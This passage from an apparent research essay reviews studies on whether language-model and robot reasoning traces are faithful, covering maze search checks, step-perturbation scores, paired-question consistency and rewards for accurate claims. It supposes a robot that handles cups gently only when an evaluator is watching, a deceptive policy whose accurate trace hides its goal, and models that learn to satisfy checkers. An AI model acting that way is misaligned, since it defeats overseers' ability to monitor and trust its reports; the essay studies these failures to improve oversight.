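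Spatial claims in text-only reasoning can also be checked exactly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the model writes out a cell-by-cell search in the format of the standard A\* algorithm. A program replays the search and rejects it if any step enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or breaks another rule of the algorithm.

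One model found a valid path in 56.2% of mazes of the type it had trained on, and only 81.1% of those paths came with a valid search. When a different model was tested on mazes that required longer searches than its training examples, 51.8% of its correct paths came with a valid search. Finding a correct path after an invalid search is like the robot going to the cup despite a false box. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which language models could reach the right answer after researchers inserted errors into their reasoning.

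Some text-only systems make part of the reasoning faithful by design. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into code and running the code gives the answer. The code therefore must have produced the answer, but the model may not have chosen that code for the reasons it gives. Wagner and colleagues did something similar for cars by computing a path from the stated actions alone.

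### Correct steps that play no part

Researchers can test text-only reasoning for causal dependence as well. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly change the numbers in one reasoning step and measure how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, since a step may matter only when the others are unreliable. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their direction:

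$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big).$$

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, meaning that changing them had almost no effect. In one example, a model had written a correct check of its work, but when the researchers introduced errors into the steps before it, the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. Similarly, a robot's reasoning trace could contain a correct box that doesn't influence the arm.

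A step with a low score may still have been useful. It may have led to later steps, which the test leaves out because the model has to answer immediately after the step under test. A score may also be low because the question is easy and needs little reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found that written reasoning had almost no influence on answers to questions about common misconceptions, and tended to have more influence on multi-step arithmetic problems. The pattern was similar in DeepThinkVLA, where false names in the trace did the most damage in tasks where the scene didn't reveal the goal.

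Editing the text may exaggerate how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares editing with a more direct intervention. The models tested follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each intermediate result. To change a step without changing its words, the researchers replace the model's internal activations at that step with activations from a run where the step had a different result. They then check whether the final answer changes to the one the new result implies.

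In Qwen3-4B, editing the words produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 76.9%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing overstates dependence. But replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, so part of the gap may come from the replacement method. The study used small models and artificial tasks, but it is a reason to treat dependence measured by editing a robot's trace as an upper estimate.

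### Comparing a model with itself

Checking whether a model answers two related questions consistently can avoid the problem of the misplaced cup. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model with a mistaken belief about X should still give opposite answers. If it answers "no" to both and argues for each, at least one argument doesn't reflect a stable way of reaching the answer.

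Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned inconsistently across two questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. For one, it compared their hemispheres, but for the other, it argued that "south of" meant little for places so far apart. It located both places correctly each time, so checking those locations against an atlas would not have revealed the inconsistency.

The share of question pairs that met the study's criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are old and the criteria were strict, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates were higher, from 3.2% to 19.6%, in earlier versions of the study, which included more ambiguous questions. Ambiguity could inflate a robot study's error rate in the same way if the study didn't define "left".

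Changing the question might also have changed which facts the model recalled. In many pairs, the models gave different facts, such as two release dates for one film. But among the models with enough cases to analyse, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs.

A robot version would use one image and two instructions, such as "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate". The cup's position doesn't depend on the instruction, so the model's bounding box for it shouldn't either. If the box moves more between the two instructions than it does when the tester repeats one of them, the description is changing with the task. This test needs no reference state, and it doesn't penalise a model that puts the cup in the same wrong place both times. A pass wouldn't show that the robot's action depends on the box.

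Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. Robot traces can be used the same way. If a box is on the wrong object, the model may have misread the scene, so an operator who sees it has a good reason to stop the arm, whether or not the box would have guided the arm. A correct box is a much weaker reason to let the arm continue.

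### What the physical scene adds

A robot has to get its premises from an image, so comparing them with the scene can show that it misread the image before inferring anything. In a logic puzzle, the premises are already in words, so the solver tests what the model infers from them. Checking perception this way doesn't require a robot, since the same check works for vision-language models that answer questions about photographs.

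Movement also gives more detail than most text answers. When a tester shifts a box, the arm may follow all, part or none of the shift, while a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same. Zhao and colleagues recover some of the missing detail by measuring the model's confidence.

A working robot also keeps producing new test cases. As objects move and the arm blocks the view, the model makes mistakes that nobody had to plant. Testers can compare each false claim with the robot's movement, although the comparison shows less when the same perceptual error affects both.

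Text-only tasks such as mazes and multiplication have no calibration error, and researchers can repeat them exactly thousands of times. Researchers might therefore reasonably study faithfulness in text first, then test whether the results hold for robots.

The original argument supports only the more modest conclusion that embodied traces contain many perceptual claims a program can score without a judge. This helps to find errors and to design tests of whether the model relies on those claims. Both kinds of check are also possible for text-only reasoning, and in either case a correct statement does not show that the model used it.

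### Goals, omissions and awareness of being tested

Suppose a robot earned reward for careful handling only when an evaluator stood beside the table, so it learned to put cups down gently when a person is in view and to drop them otherwise. In both cases, its trace correctly gives the positions of the cup, plate and gripper. A checker would report 100% accuracy and, if the trace contains nothing else, 100% coverage.

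Even requiring the trace to list every visible object wouldn't solve this. A correct box for the person would show that someone is present, but not that the robot moves differently because of them. Similarly, if a trace includes "This is a simulator," a checker can confirm that this is true, but not whether it affects what the robot does.

A tester could remove the person, keep everything else the same, and compare the movements. If the robot handles the cup differently and the trace doesn't explain why, the trace has left out something important. But it is hard to know what to remove. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), most research on written reasoning plants one known cue in the prompt and measures one expected effect. The paper instead describes an automatic search for factors that change a language model's behaviour. The search also found reasoning that left out important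 parts of the decision. A robot's surroundings contain many more possible factors, such as lighting, camera angle and the layout of the room.

A robot's goal is also hard to check, because each "move right" in a trace may match both the scene and the movement while the moves together bring a cup to the edge of the table. The record would show where the cup ended up, but not whether the robot's training favoured that result or the robot missed the plate it was aiming for.

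A deceptive policy, one whose text hides the goal of its actions, could report every position correctly. Training might even favour accurate positions in such a policy, because the check would expose false positions but not a misleading account of its goal. An honest policy and a deceptive one could therefore have the same accuracy, so the score would not help distinguish them.

The check limits what a trace can conceal. If a trace includes the claim that a knife is in a drawer, but the camera shows it in the gripper, the checker will flag the claim. A trace can then conceal things only through omissions, vague statements, or claims about goals and reasons, so people should look at these when spatial accuracy is high.

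### Rewarding accurate claims

Training for success alone doesn't guarantee accurate traces, so developers might add a reward for accuracy. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one of their maze models for correct paths, the share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The decline isn't inevitable, since nearly all the searches stayed valid on familiar mazes in a model trained on another type of maze.

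Valid searches weren't necessary for good performance. A model trained on searches taken from unrelated mazes produced no valid searches, but it solved 95.4% of one type of unfamiliar maze, compared with 62.1% for a model trained on searches that matched their mazes. Rewarding such a model for success does not push it toward accurate reasoning.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* found a weaker connection between reasoning text and planned paths in driving. An annotator compared the text of two Alpamayo models, one before and one after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The model trained with reinforcement learning often planned better paths even when its text was no better or fitted the scene less well.

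Rewarding a model for accurate claims would make its claims more accurate, but it wouldn't necessarily make its actions depend on them. The model could learn to describe the scene better while still choosing its movements directly from the image. The more accurate traces would help a person who wants to know what is on the table, but they might be no more faithful.

Rewarding a model for passing the check would also make the check less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the checker catches 90 of them. Suppose training against the checker then removes 80 of the errors it catches and none of the 10 it misses. The checker would now catch only 10 of the 20 remaining errors.

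| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 20 |
| False claims the checker catches | 90 | 10 |
| Error rate the checker reports | 9% | 1% |
| True error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 50% |

Accuracy has improved, but the checker now misses half of the remaining errors. Researchers also have only 20 naturally occurring false claims, down from 100, for studying whether the robot's movements depend on its claims. This matters most for studies that only observe the robot, since testers can otherwise create false claims by editing the reasoning trace.

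A model may also satisfy a formal check with text that has little to do with its reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a language model for writing a complete Lean proof after its written reasoning. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did were usually a single opaque command that bore little resemblance to the reasoning. A robot model could similarly pass a spatial check by adding correct boxes to its trace for objects unrelated to the task.

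Rewarding dependence directly is harder. The Pinocchio study tried two such rewards. One favored reasoning from which the final path could be predicted, and the other was based on swapping in reasoning from other cases. With the predictability reward, 25.0% of outputs on the German test passed every consistency check, down from 27.7% before training. With the swapping reward, 43.9% passed, about the same as the 43.4% for training on the path alone. These scores measure consistency, so they don't show whether either reward made the path depend more on the text.

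Removing unused steps may be more promising. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in a language model's own reasoning, then trained the model on what remained. On MATH, the reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. A robot developer could similarly drop claims that don't affect the action, which would also save time. But a claim about a kettle may have no effect until the kettle is in the way, so the developer would need to measure the claim's effect in scenes where it should matter.

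If developers reward accuracy, they should keep some of the checks out of training. They could train against an object detector and evaluate with hand-marked images, or reward accurate boxes and separately check contact claims. If accuracy rises on the rewarded check but not on the other, the model has probably adapted to the checker. Running the editing tests before and after training would show whether the robot's actions now depend more on its claims.
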